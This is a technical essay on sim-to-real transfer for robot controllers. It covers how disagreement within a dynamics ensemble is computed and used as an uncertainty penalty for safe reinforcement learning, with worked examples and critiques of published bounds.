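# Sim-to-Real Transfer with a Dynamics Ensemble: Model Disagreement as an Uncertainty Estimate for Robust Control

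## Why do controllers trained on a model fail on the real system, and what is an ensemble meant to add?

Sim-to-real transfer means training a controller in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical machine. Robotics groups work this way because a simulated robot runs faster than real time and can fall thousands of times without damage. No simulator reproduces the physical world exactly, so a controller that does well in simulation may fail on hardware. One response is to use a dynamics ensemble, a set of models that each predict what the system will do next from the same situation and command. Where the predictions disagree, the designer takes the disagreement as a warning that the models may be wrong and makes the controller more cautious there.

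### A robot that could not take one step

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained walking controllers in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot with twelve motorised joints. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller by trial and error to raise a numerical score, and repeated the training with three different models of the motors.

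The first motor model was ideal and delivered any commanded torque at once. The second ran the motors' actual control code, with physical parameters taken from experiments and design files, and the team tuned it for more than a week. Controllers trained on either model fell before completing a step on the real robot. The limbs shook violently, and the team thought this was probably because the models did not account properly for the delays between command and torque. The third model was a small neural network fitted to less than four minutes of recordings from the real joints. Controllers trained with that network walked on the real robot, and one reached 1.5 metres per second, compared with 1.58 in simulation.

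Only the motor model changed, so the failures came from that part of the simulator. The second version failed even though its motor model was carefully engineered.

### States, policies and budgets

The *state* $s$ describes the robot at one moment, for instance its joint angles, velocities and body tilt. An *action* $a$ is a command, such as a target angle for each joint. Training produces a *policy* $\pi$, the rule that picks an action in each state. A *dynamics model* $p$ takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, or a probability distribution over next states. A physics simulator is one kind of dynamics model, and a neural network fitted to recorded motion is another.

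The *reward* $r(s,a)$ scores each step, for example by how closely the robot follows a commanded speed. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum

$$J_p(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the subscript $p$ is a reminder that the sum depends on the dynamics under which the policy runs.

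A *cost* $c(s,a)$ measures safety separately from reward by counting unsafe events such as falls or collisions. $C_p(\pi)$ is its expected discounted sum, and the *budget* $d$ is the largest value of that sum a policy may incur. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) states the whole task as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the goal is to maximise $J_{p^\star}(\pi)$ subject to $C_{p^\star}(\pi)\le d$, where $p^\star$ is the real system, which the trainer cannot access. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost of 1 at every step adds up to 100, so a budget of 1 allows an unsafe event in roughly one step out of a hundred. Because the limit applies to an average over runs, a policy can satisfy it and still fall in some of them.

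### The gap

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *reality gap* from the *performance gap*. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. For dynamics, the paper defines it as the average divergence between the simulator's next-state distribution and the real one, over the states and actions that occur in reality. The performance gap is the difference between a given policy's performance in simulation and in reality, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$. No simulator can close the reality gap completely, but a policy still transfers if its behaviour does not depend on the simulator's errors.

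A legged robot's simulator can differ from the real robot in many ways. Simulators usually replace real contact, in which materials deform and feet alternate between sticking and slipping, with simplified point contacts and friction laws. A drop in battery voltage lowers the torque that the motors can deliver, but engineers rarely model the battery. Parts wear, and every simulator approximates continuous motion with discrete time steps. Some of these errors are wrong parameter values in a correct equation, such as a leg mass that is 10% off. Others come from physics that the model leaves out, which adjusting its existing parameters can't add. For example, no choice of leg mass or floor friction would have put the missing delays into ANYmal's ideal motor model.

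Training also makes a modest simulator error worse, because it keeps whatever scores best in the simulator, including behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, give this as a reason not to train against a single simulator. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, found a related problem when they trained separate policies for a simulated one-legged hopper with the torso mass set to 3, 6 and 9. Each policy became unstable at even slightly different masses, and the hopper fell when it tried to move forward.

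Model error also depends on which states the policy takes the robot into. The ANYmal motor network had an average torque error of 0.740 newton-metres on held-out recordings of the kind it was fitted to, but 0.966 on motions produced by the trained policies. The held-out test therefore understated the error on those motions by almost a quarter, though even the higher error was far below the ideal model's 5.74.

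### Averaging over simulators, or guarding against the worst

*Domain randomization* trains one policy across many simulators whose physical parameters are drawn at random. The objective is the average $\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}[J_{p_\xi}(\pi)]$ over a distribution $\mu$ of parameter settings $\xi$. Peng and colleagues used it to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They randomized 95 parameters, including the mass of each link, the friction of the puck and the time between actions, and held most of them fixed within each episode. The policy had a memory of past states and actions, which it could use to adapt to the episode's dynamics, and it worked on the real arm without further training. Hwangbo and colleagues also randomized parameters, in addition to using the motor network. They trained with 30 versions of ANYmal, shifting link masses by up to 15% and centres of mass by up to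 two centimetres.

The method is popular because it is easy to implement. Simulators can run the variants in parallel, and the learning algorithm does not change. It sacrifices some performance, as Hwangbo and colleagues acknowledge, because a policy that must suit every variant may suit none of them perfectly. It can also be unsafe, because an acceptable average cost can hide a high cost in one variant. Suppose a policy incurs no cost in nine simulators and a cost of 10 in the tenth. Its average cost is 1, which meets a budget of 1, but if the real floor resembles the tenth simulator, the robot will incur ten times the budgeted cost.

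As and colleagues construct a case in which a policy fails for a reason other than averaging. From a start state, two actions lead at random to one of two end states. One end state gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step from then on; the other gives no reward and incurs no cost. In every simulator the first action reaches the rewarding state with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and the second with probability $\tfrac12$. In reality both probabilities are higher by $\varepsilon$. The cost budget is $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)$. In simulation the first action meets it exactly and earns more reward, so training selects it. In reality that action costs $\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}(\tfrac12+2\varepsilon)$ and exceeds the budget, while the second action would have met it. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the budget is 54.45 and the real cost 59.4. The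 proof works for any $\varepsilon$ up to a quarter, however small, so even simulators very close to reality do not guarantee a safe policy when training uses the whole budget. On a small race car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped, policies trained by plain domain randomization also met the budget in simulation and exceeded it on the real machines.

*Robust control* starts from the opposite end. The designer specifies an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$, the set of model errors (or, equivalently, of possible dynamics) against which the controller must stay safe, and then plans for its worst member:

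$$\max_\pi \min_{p\in\mathcal{U}} J_p(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{p\in\mathcal{U}} C_p(\pi)\le d.$$

If the real system lies inside the set, a policy that solves this problem is safe on the real system, because the policy must be safe on every system in the set, not just on average.

This problem is hard to solve. Rajeswaran and colleagues noted in 2016 that most results in the field concerned linear systems or problems with finitely many states, neither of which describes a walking robot well. Researchers have built versions for deep neural networks since 2020, but As and colleagues, who were proposing an alternative, still judged the provably safe methods hard to scale and disruptive to existing training software. Adding a cost constraint makes the problem harder, because the worst case for reward and the worst case for cost can be different systems. For example, a heavy torso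 may slow the robot most, while a slippery floor makes it most likely to fall. Someone also has to choose how large the set of systems should be. The real robot may lie outside a set that is too small, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply to it, but a set that is too large may make standing still the safest policy.

### What disagreement could add

Both remedies work with a collection of possible systems, and in their basic form neither gives the policy a signal about where the model is uncertain. An ensemble can supply one. Every member predicts the next state from the same current state and action, and the spread of these predictions, called *disagreement*, gives a number for that state and action. The designer can use this number to steer the robot away from uncertain situations without making it overly cautious everywhere.

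Several copies of a quadruped simulator that differ only in floor friction predict the same motion for a leg while it swings through the air, because friction has no effect on that foot. When the foot lands and pushes sideways, it grips in some copies and slides in others, so their predictions differ. Penalizing a policy for this disagreement encourages it to push less hard at that moment, but not to slow the swing.

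*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the process itself, such as sensor noise or loose gravel that shifts differently under the foot each time, and would remain even with more data or a perfect model. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the friction of a floor on which the robot has never walked, and should vanish in the limit of infinite data. A single neural network that outputs a mean and a variance can represent aleatoric but not epistemic uncertainty. Chua and colleagues warn that its variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike its training data, which is where a controller would need it. They compare several networks to capture the epistemic part.

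### Two kinds of ensemble

The members of an ensemble can differ for two quite different reasons, and the literature uses the same word for both.

A *learned ensemble* is several neural-network dynamics models trained on data from the same system. Chua and colleagues use five, each trained on its own resample of the recorded transitions, drawn with replacement. Dense recordings constrain the networks to make nearly the same predictions, but far from the data nothing forces them to agree. A wide spread therefore means that the data don't determine the prediction.

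A *simulator ensemble* consists of several copies of a physics simulator with different physical parameters. An engineer chooses which parameters to vary, such as mass and friction, and over what ranges. The spread in the copies' predictions shows how sensitive the prediction is to those parameters, and running the simulators for longer will not shrink it. Anything the engineer left out adds nothing to the spread. In *Model-based Generalization under Parameter Uncertainty using Path Integral Control*, Abraham, Handa and colleagues (2020) plan a robot arm's motions online with ten such copies, and their derivation assumes that the true parameters lie near the sampled ones.

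In some simulator ensembles, the members differ only because the dataset is finite. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, repeatedly fit a simulator's parameters to resampled data, so the spread among the fitted simulators vanishes as the data grow. They contrast this with domain randomization, whose main purpose is to cover a mismatch between simulator and reality. A small spread in their ensemble would show that the parameters are well estimated, but not that the simulator's equations are right.

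### How spread became a penalty

Rajeswaran and colleagues brought simulator ensembles into deep reinforcement learning in 2016 as a compromise between the two older remedies. In each round, their method, EPOpt, draws 240 simulators, runs the policy once in each, and updates the policy using only the worst-scoring fraction, typically a tenth. Setting the fraction to one is equivalent to domain randomization, and a fraction near zero approaches optimizing for the worst case. The hopper trained this way stayed upright across the whole range of torso masses. When training varied only the other parameters, it still handled many masses, though less well than when mass was varied too. However, EPOpt compares total scores and does not measure whether the simulators predict different next states.

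That idea came from work on prediction. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained several neural networks on one task, combined their outputs, and found higher uncertainty on examples from outside the training distribution. Chua and colleagues applied the technique to dynamics models in 2018, in an algorithm called PETS. On a simulated running task, PETS matched strong methods that learn without a dynamics model, using 8 times less data than one of them and 125 times less than another. PETS ranks action sequences by their expected reward across the networks' predictions, so disagreement between the networks can affect the average but is not penalized separately.

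Work on offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from a fixed dataset, introduced a penalty for model disagreement in 2020. Yu and colleagues, and separately Kidambi and colleagues, penalised policies for visiting states where the members of a learned ensemble disagree. SPiDR later added a similar penalty, based on disagreement among simulators, to the safety cost.

All of these penalties rely on inferring the models' error from their spread. If two models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but models that agree can still all be wrong. In the three-state example, all the simulators assign the same probabilities to the same outcomes, and all are wrong by $\varepsilon$. To base a safety argument on disagreement, we therefore have to establish when agreement among models is evidence that they are right.

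## How is disagreement computed, and what does the number measure?

The simplest measure of disagreement is a variance. Suppose $n$ ensemble members each predict how many centimetres a robot's body will move in the next fiftieth of a second. Call the predictions $f_1,\dots,f_n$ and their mean $\bar f$. The variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from $\bar f$. We can relate it to model error with a few lines of algebra.

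### What the variance leaves out

Let $y$ be the distance the real robot moves. Each member's error is the sum of two parts, $f_i-y=(f_i-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$. Squaring this and averaging over the members produces a cross term, $2(\bar f-y)\cdot\frac1n\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)$, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. What remains is

$$\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i (f_i-y)^2}_{\text{average squared error}}=\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{squared error of the mean}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

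The identity is exact for any set of predictions. If the state has many dimensions, the identity holds in each dimension and therefore for the sum over dimensions. Machine-learning researchers call it the ambiguity decomposition and credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in the 1990s. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) contains a proof that also covers members with unequal weights. The variance term does not depend on $y$, as *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) points out.

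Suppose five members predict 1.00, 1.02, 0.98, 1.01 and 0.99 cm, and the robot moves 1.20 cm. The mean prediction is 1.00 cm and the variance is 0.0002 cm², which is half a percent of the members' average squared error of 0.0402 cm². The mean is off by 0.20 cm, about 14 times the standard deviation of 0.014 cm. The variance would still be 0.0002 cm² if the robot had moved exactly 1.00 cm, because it depends only on the predictions.

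Disagreement therefore gives a lower bound on the members' error, but no upper bound. Their average squared error cannot be smaller than the variance of their predictions, so at least one member must be wrong by at least one standard deviation.

Forecasters use the same identity for an almost opposite purpose. They rearrange it to show that the squared error of the mean equals the average squared error minus the variance, so for a given average error, more disagreement makes the mean more accurate. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) uses this to explain why some models add more than others to a forecasting team. The two uses are compatible because a controller does not know the average error, and its designer hopes that this error rises when the members disagree more.

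### Variances, standard deviations and largest gaps

A robot's state has many dimensions, and a penalty needs one number. As and colleagues add up the variances:

$$v(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{\dim(\mathcal S)}\operatorname{Var}(s_{1,j},\dots,s_{n,j}),$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is dimension $j$ of the next state that simulator $i$ returns for the same state and action. In a simulator ensemble, the sum also depends on how widely the engineer varied the parameters. For small variations the predictions spread roughly in proportion to the parameters, so doubling every parameter's range about quadruples $v$, although nothing about the robot has changed.

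The sum also mixes units. Joint velocities in radians per second usually vary far more than body height in metres, so a disagreement about velocity can outweigh a disagreement about whether the robot is falling. Dividing each dimension by its typical variation reduces the problem, but the designer then has to decide what counts as typical.

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a five-member ensemble for the ANYmal quadruped and used the spread of the members' mean predictions as a penalty. Their equation gives the spread as the variance, but in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) found that the released code computes the standard deviation, and Li confirmed that this was the intention.

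The choice between variance and standard deviation matters because error is a distance and variance is in squared units. The penalty used by As and colleagues is meant to be at least as large as the *Wasserstein distance* between the simulated and real next-state distributions, which is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If both systems are deterministic, this is the distance between the two next states. The penalty is the disagreement multiplied by a *penalty weight* $\lambda$. In the example above, $\lambda = 1{,}000$ turns the variance of 0.0002 into the true error of 0.20. If the standard deviation and the error were both ten times smaller, the variance would fall to 0.000002, and the same $\lambda$ would give a penalty of 0.002 for an error of 0.02. A weight of 14 on the standard deviation would give approximately the true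 error in both cases.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use the largest distance between any two members' predictions,

$$\operatorname{disc}(s,a)=\max_{i,j}\lVert f_i(s,a)-f_j(s,a)\rVert_2,$$

and treat a state and action as unknown if this exceeds a threshold. The measure is already a distance, and a single member can determine it. That is useful when the odd one out is right. If four members predict 1.00 and a fifth predicts 1.20, the largest gap is 0.20 and the standard deviation 0.08. Adding fifteen more members that predict 1.00 reduces the standard deviation to 0.04 and leaves the gap at 0.20.

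The drawback is that the largest gap between predictions tends to grow with ensemble size through ordinary scatter alone. If the predictions follow a normal distribution, the expected largest gap is 2.3 standard deviations with five members and 3.7 with twenty, so a threshold tuned for one ensemble size is wrong for another. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) found that measures based on a maximum shifted as they added members on simulated running and hopping tasks, while the ensemble standard deviation and variance changed least.

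### The noise that members predict themselves

Many learned ensembles consist of networks that each output a Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The ensemble's combined prediction is a mixture: pick a member at random, then draw from its Gaussian. By the law of total variance, the variance of that draw is the average variance within members plus the variance between their means:

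$$\operatorname{Var}(s')=\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose each of the five members above also predicts a standard deviation of 0.05. The aleatoric term is then 0.0025 and the epistemic term 0.0002, so predicted noise makes up 93% of the total. If the means were twice as far apart, the total would rise only from 0.0027 to 0.0033. This total is the "ensemble variance" that Lu and colleagues tested, so their measure responds weakly to disagreement where a system is noisy.

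Drawing one next state from each member and taking the variance of the draws also mixes both terms. In *Bridging Active Exploration and Uncertainty-Aware Deployment Using Probabilistic Ensemble Neural Network Dynamics*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2023) reject this measure for exploration because it would make a robot seek out noise that more data cannot reduce. They use it when the trained robot is running, since unpredictable motion is a hazard whatever its source. The formula of As and colleagues also works on sampled next states. A deterministic simulator always returns the same next state for a given state and action, so the aleatoric term is zero. If engineers add random pushes to the simulation, these also raise $v$.

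Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, ignore the distance between the means altogether. Their penalty is

$$u(s,a)=\max_i\lVert\Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert_F,$$

the largest noise that any member predicts, where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. They describe it as a standard deviation, although they use the same symbol $\Sigma_i$ for the Gaussian's covariance. In the running example the value is 0.05, and it would stay at 0.05 if the members' means were a metre apart. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no theoretical guarantee. The meta-review from NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, singled out the mismatch between its theory and its implementation as the reviewers' main reservation.

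Predicted noise might still follow error because of how the networks are trained. Chua and colleagues train each network with a loss that, in one dimension, is $(\mu-y)^2/\sigma^2+\log\sigma^2$. For a fixed $\mu$, the best $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error on similar recorded transitions. A network that cannot fit some motion and misses it by 0.20 every time will learn a $\sigma$ near 0.20 there, even if the motion contains no randomness. The "aleatoric" term can therefore include systematic error that the spread of the means omits, but only where recordings exist to reveal that error.

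The loss also affects whether predicted noise follows error. Singh found that the code released by Li and colleagues draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and squares its distance from the recorded state. The expected value of that loss is $(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2$, which is smallest at $\sigma=0$ however noisy the robot is. Training with this loss would therefore give low aleatoric values whether or not the environment was random, though Li and colleagues had read their low values as a sign that it contained little randomness.

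### Divergences between distributions

Some measures compare the members' whole distributions. For exploration, Kim and colleagues use the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the entropy of the mixture minus the average entropy of the members:

$$D=H\Big(\frac1n\sum_i p_i\Big)-\frac1n\sum_i H(p_i),\qquad H(p)=-\log\int p(x)^2\,dx.$$

This version of entropy has a closed form for mixtures of Gaussians, so a controller can calculate it in real time. The divergence is zero if all members predict the same distribution, and it grows as their means separate relative to the noise they predict. For the five members with $\sigma_i=0.05$ it is about 0.04, but it would be 1.13 with the same means if every $\sigma_i$ shrank to 0.005. With five equally noisy members it can't exceed $\log 5\approx1.61$, so moving the Gaussians further apart has almost no effect once they no longer overlap. The divergence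 is therefore suited to testing whether the members differ by more than noise, but not to estimating how many centimetres the prediction may be off.

Lu and colleagues tested two other measures of this type. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a randomly chosen member and the rest combined. The other is the variance of the log-likelihoods that all members assign to a next state sampled from one member. Both are very sensitive to the predicted noise. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the KL divergence is the squared gap between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$. A gap of 0.04 gives a divergence of 0.32 when $\sigma=0.05$ and 32 when $\sigma=0.005$, so a tenfold error in $\sigma$ changes the result a hundredfold.

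The table compares the main measures on the same five predictions, with a predicted standard deviation of 0.05 for each member.

| Measure | Value | Units | Main sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of member means | 0.0002 | cm² | Exaggerates large spreads relative to small ones |
| Standard deviation of member means | 0.014 | cm | Dilutes a lone dissenting member |
| Largest pairwise distance | 0.04 | cm | Grows with the number of members |
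| Largest predicted standard deviation | 0.05 | cm | Ignores differences between means |
| Total variance | 0.0027 | cm² | Dominated by predicted noise |
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.04 | none | Depends on predicted noise and levels off |
| *Actual error of the mean* | *0.20* | *cm* | |

### How the members come to differ

Any formula for disagreement can measure only the differences that the builder created among the ensemble's members. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that the ambiguity decomposition is a case of the split of error into bias and variance. The variance can be over training sets, random initial weights or a fixed list of finished models. Anything the members share adds no disagreement, and its effect stays in the squared error of their mean prediction.

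The easiest way to make ensemble members differ is to vary how they are trained. Kidambi and colleagues train four networks on the same data, each with different initial weights and a different order of examples. Kim and colleagues vary only the initial weights. Where data are sparse, the initial weights still influence the networks' predictions after training.

Chua and colleagues resample the recorded transitions with replacement, drawing as many as were recorded, so each member trains on about 63% of the distinct transitions on average. Missing the rest has little effect on predictions for a motion that the robot has repeated thousands of times. But if a stumble appears in only one transition, there is a 90% chance that at least one of five members never trains on it, and that member's prediction may then differ from the others'.

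Builders must also decide how much of the network the members share. In Li and colleagues' design, a recurrent network called the trunk summarises the robot's recent history, and five small output networks called heads each predict the next observation from that summary. This takes much less computation than five full networks. But Singh calculated that each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others, and if the trunk discards a piece of information, no head can recover it. In Singh's measurements, the spread of separately trained networks came closer to the true error, though it was still too small. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model* (2026) keeps the shared trunk but trains each head on its own resample of the data during a warm-up phase. It compares this with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs a single network ten times,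 switching off random units each time, and takes the variance of the results.

Adding members helps less than one might expect. *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) gives the standard formula for members with the same architecture. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of one member's prediction over repeated training runs, and $\rho$ the correlation between two members. The expected squared error of the ensemble mean is then

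$$\text{noise}+\text{bias}^2+\frac{\tau^2}{n}\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big],$$

and the expected disagreement is $\tau^2\,\frac{n-1}{n}(1-\rho)$. With $\rho=0.5$, going from five members to twenty raises the expected disagreement from $0.40\,\tau^2$ to $0.475\,\tau^2$, and no number of members can raise it above $0.5\,\tau^2$. The bias, which is the error that all members share on average, does not appear in the disagreement at any ensemble size. In practice ensembles are small. Yu and colleagues calculate their penalty from seven members but generate transitions with only the best five. Lu and colleagues found no number that was best across tasks.

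### Carrying the spread along a rollout

Every formula so far covers one step. To predict further ahead, a program feeds each prediction back in as the next starting state, which produces a *rollout*. An ensemble also requires a rule for which member receives which prediction.

Chua and colleagues start 20 simulated copies of the robot, called particles, from the current state. In one version of their method, each particle stays with the same member for the whole rollout. The variance between the members' average outcomes then gives the epistemic part, and the average variance among particles of the same member gives the aleatoric part. In another version, each particle switches to a random member at every step, as in Yu and colleagues' rollouts. In Li and colleagues' equations, every member instead receives the ensemble mean as the next observation.

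Suppose that each of the five members repeats its prediction from the start of this section for 100 steps, with no noise, while the real robot moves 1.20 cm per step and ends at 120 cm. All three methods predict about 100 cm on average, an error of about 20 cm. If each member continues from its own predictions, they end at 100, 102, 98, 101 and 99 cm, with a standard deviation of 1.4 cm. With random switching, the members' differences partly cancel, and the standard deviation is 0.14 cm. Feeding every member the mean puts them all back in the same place before each step, so the standard deviation at the last step is still 0.014 cm. The error is 14, 141 and 1,414 standard deviations respectively.

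Keeping one member per particle is the most faithful of the three methods when the uncertainty is about something fixed. If the floor is more slippery than in the models, it is more slippery at every step, and Chua and colleagues justify the method by arguing that the true dynamics do not change over time. Feeding in the mean is also a problem at contacts, because if a foot grips in some members' predictions and slides in others, the mean is a half-slide that no member predicts, and every member's next prediction starts from it.

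A one-step spread is still the appropriate quantity for a penalty that applies at every step. In the method of As and colleagues, a single simulator advances each rollout. At each step the other simulators predict the next state from the same state and action, and the program records the variance and discards those predictions. The penalties add up over the rollout, so the spread does not need to accumulate. The spread at step 100 covers only that step, so it is a poor error bar for the robot's position, which also includes error from earlier steps. When Singh rolled out the members of Li and colleagues' released model separately, the spread came much closer to the accumulated error but remained too small. Singh did not test the rollout that the released code uses for policy training, which assigns one member to each simulated environment.

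## How does an error in the model become a safety violation?

The effect of a prediction error on safety depends on what happens after it. If the real robot's foot lands a centimetre from where the simulator predicted, the robot may keep walking, or it may trip and incur cost for many steps. To convert errors into cost, we need the *cost value* $V(s)$, the expected discounted cost that a policy $\pi$ incurs on the real system from state $s$. Its average over the start states is the real cost $C_{p^\star}(\pi)$.

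### From one wrong step to the total cost

Imagine a run that follows the simulator $\hat p$ for its first $t$ steps and the real system $p^\star$ from then on, and let $H_t$ be its expected cost. $H_0$ is the real cost, and $H_t$ approaches the simulated cost as $t$ grows. A run with $t$ simulated steps and a run with $t+1$ are alike up to the state $s_t$ and action $a_t$. The next state then comes from reality in one run and from the simulator in the other, and both continue in reality. Their expected costs therefore differ by

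$$H_{t+1}-H_t=\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat p,\pi}\big[g(s_t,a_t)\big],\qquad g(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^\star}V(s').$$

Adding these differences over all $t$ cancels every intermediate $H_t$ and leaves the *telescoping lemma*:

$$C_{\hat p}(\pi)-C_{p^\star}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t+1}g(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This identity is exact. It takes its states from the simulator and its values, $V$, from the real system, so $V$ already includes whatever happens after the real robot leaves the simulated path.

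The next step needs an assumption. $V$ satisfies the *Lipschitz condition* with constant $L$ if $|V(s)-V(s')|\le L\lVert s-s'\rVert$ for all pairs of states, so $L$ is the most that future cost can change per unit of distance. Moving probability over a distance $x$ then changes the expected future cost by at most $Lx$. Turning the simulator's next-state distribution into the real one takes an average movement of $W(s,a)$, the Wasserstein distance, so $|g(s,a)|\le L\,W(s,a)$. Hence

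$$C_{p^\star}(\pi)\;\le\; C_{\hat p}(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{\hat p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\cdot\gamma L\,W(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Averaging both sides over many randomized simulators gives the bound that As and colleagues use. In their conference slides they call it the simulation lemma, after a result that Kearns and Singh published in 2002 for systems with finitely many states. The bound assumes that the simulator and the real system have the same cost function and the same distribution of start states.

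The extra $\gamma$ appears because an error in the next state takes effect one step after the action. If the simulator is off by 1 mm at every step, $L$ is 20 per metre and $\gamma=0.99$, each step adds 0.0198 and the whole run adds 1.98. A policy with a budget of 1 could then exceed it in reality even if its simulated cost were zero.

### Counting the horizon once

To write the sum as an average, As and colleagues weight step $t$ by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so that the weights add up to 1. The correction is then $\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}$ times the weighted average of $W$. The factor $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, often called the effective horizon, converts the average back into a total.

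During training, the algorithm adds a penalty to the cost of each step and then takes the discounted sum of the penalized costs. This sum already accounts for the effective horizon, $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, so a penalty of $\gamma L W$ per step is enough. The published penalty is $\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}$ times the largest $W$ among the simulators, which counts the horizon twice. The paper's proof of safety adds only the smaller amount, and Yu and colleagues, who use weights that add up to $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$, derive a penalty without the extra factor.

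A penalty that is too large doesn't undermine safety, but at $\gamma=0.99$ this one is 100 times what the argument requires. The experiments don't depend on the formula, because As and colleagues replace the unknown distance with disagreement and tune the weight. An engineer who knew $L$ and used it in the published formula would get a robot that is far too cautious, or find that no policy met the budget.

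The paper also makes a smaller mistake by defining $L$ with the 1-norm, which adds up the differences in each dimension, and $W$ with Euclidean distance. Both need the same measure of distance, and converting between the two can introduce a factor of up to the square root of the number of state dimensions.

### The three-state example with numbers

We can check all of this by hand in the three-state example described earlier. The start state is at position 0, the costly state at 1 and the harmless state at 2, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$. A robot that lands in the costly state stays there at a cost of 1 per step. The total discounted cost is 10 measured from arrival, or 9 measured from the start.

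In every simulator, the first action leads to the costly state with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5. The real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. The simulators misplace a tenth of the probability by one unit of distance, so $W=0.1$ for both actions. The cost value is 10 at position 1 and 0 at position 2, so $L=10$. The exact penalty at the start state is $0.9\times10\times0.1=0.9$, and it is zero afterwards because the simulators' probabilities are correct at the other two states. The budget is 5.4.

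| Action | Simulated cost | Real cost | Simulated cost plus 0.9 | Simulated cost plus 9 (published coefficient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 14.4 |
| Second | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 13.5 |

Plain domain randomization again chooses the first action, whose real cost is 6.3. With the penalty of 0.9, only the second action is allowed, and its real cost is exactly 5.4. Even a policy that took the first action occasionally would exceed the budget. With the published coefficient, neither action is allowed, so the penalized problem has no solution even though a safe policy exists.

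The penalized cost equals the real cost here because the simulators' error is in the dangerous direction and lies between the two states where $V$ changes fastest. If the real probabilities were instead 0.1 lower than the simulated ones, the first action's real cost would be 4.5. The penalty would still rule it out, because the bound depends on the size of an error and not its sign, so $W$ and $L$ would be unchanged.

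In less contrived experiments, As and colleagues trained policies for six simulated tasks and tested them under dynamics that the training had not covered, such as different friction or a more realistic tyre model. In all six tasks, the error was again in the dangerous direction, with the training simulators underestimating the cost of policies trained with plain domain randomization.

### Long horizons

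The model can introduce an error at every step, and each error can affect every later step. The effective horizon therefore tends to appear twice in a bound on total cost, once for the number of errors and once for the consequences of each. In the Wasserstein bound, $L$ includes the second factor.

It is visible in versions that avoid the Lipschitz condition. If the cost per step lies between 0 and $c_{\max}$, then $V$ lies between 0 and $\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$, whatever its shape. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use this fact to bound the gap by

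$$\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

Here $\varepsilon_T$ is the average *total variation distance* between the distributions of simulated and real next states. This distance is the share of probability that the two distributions place differently. $\varepsilon_0$ is the same distance for the start states, which this version allows to differ between simulation and reality.

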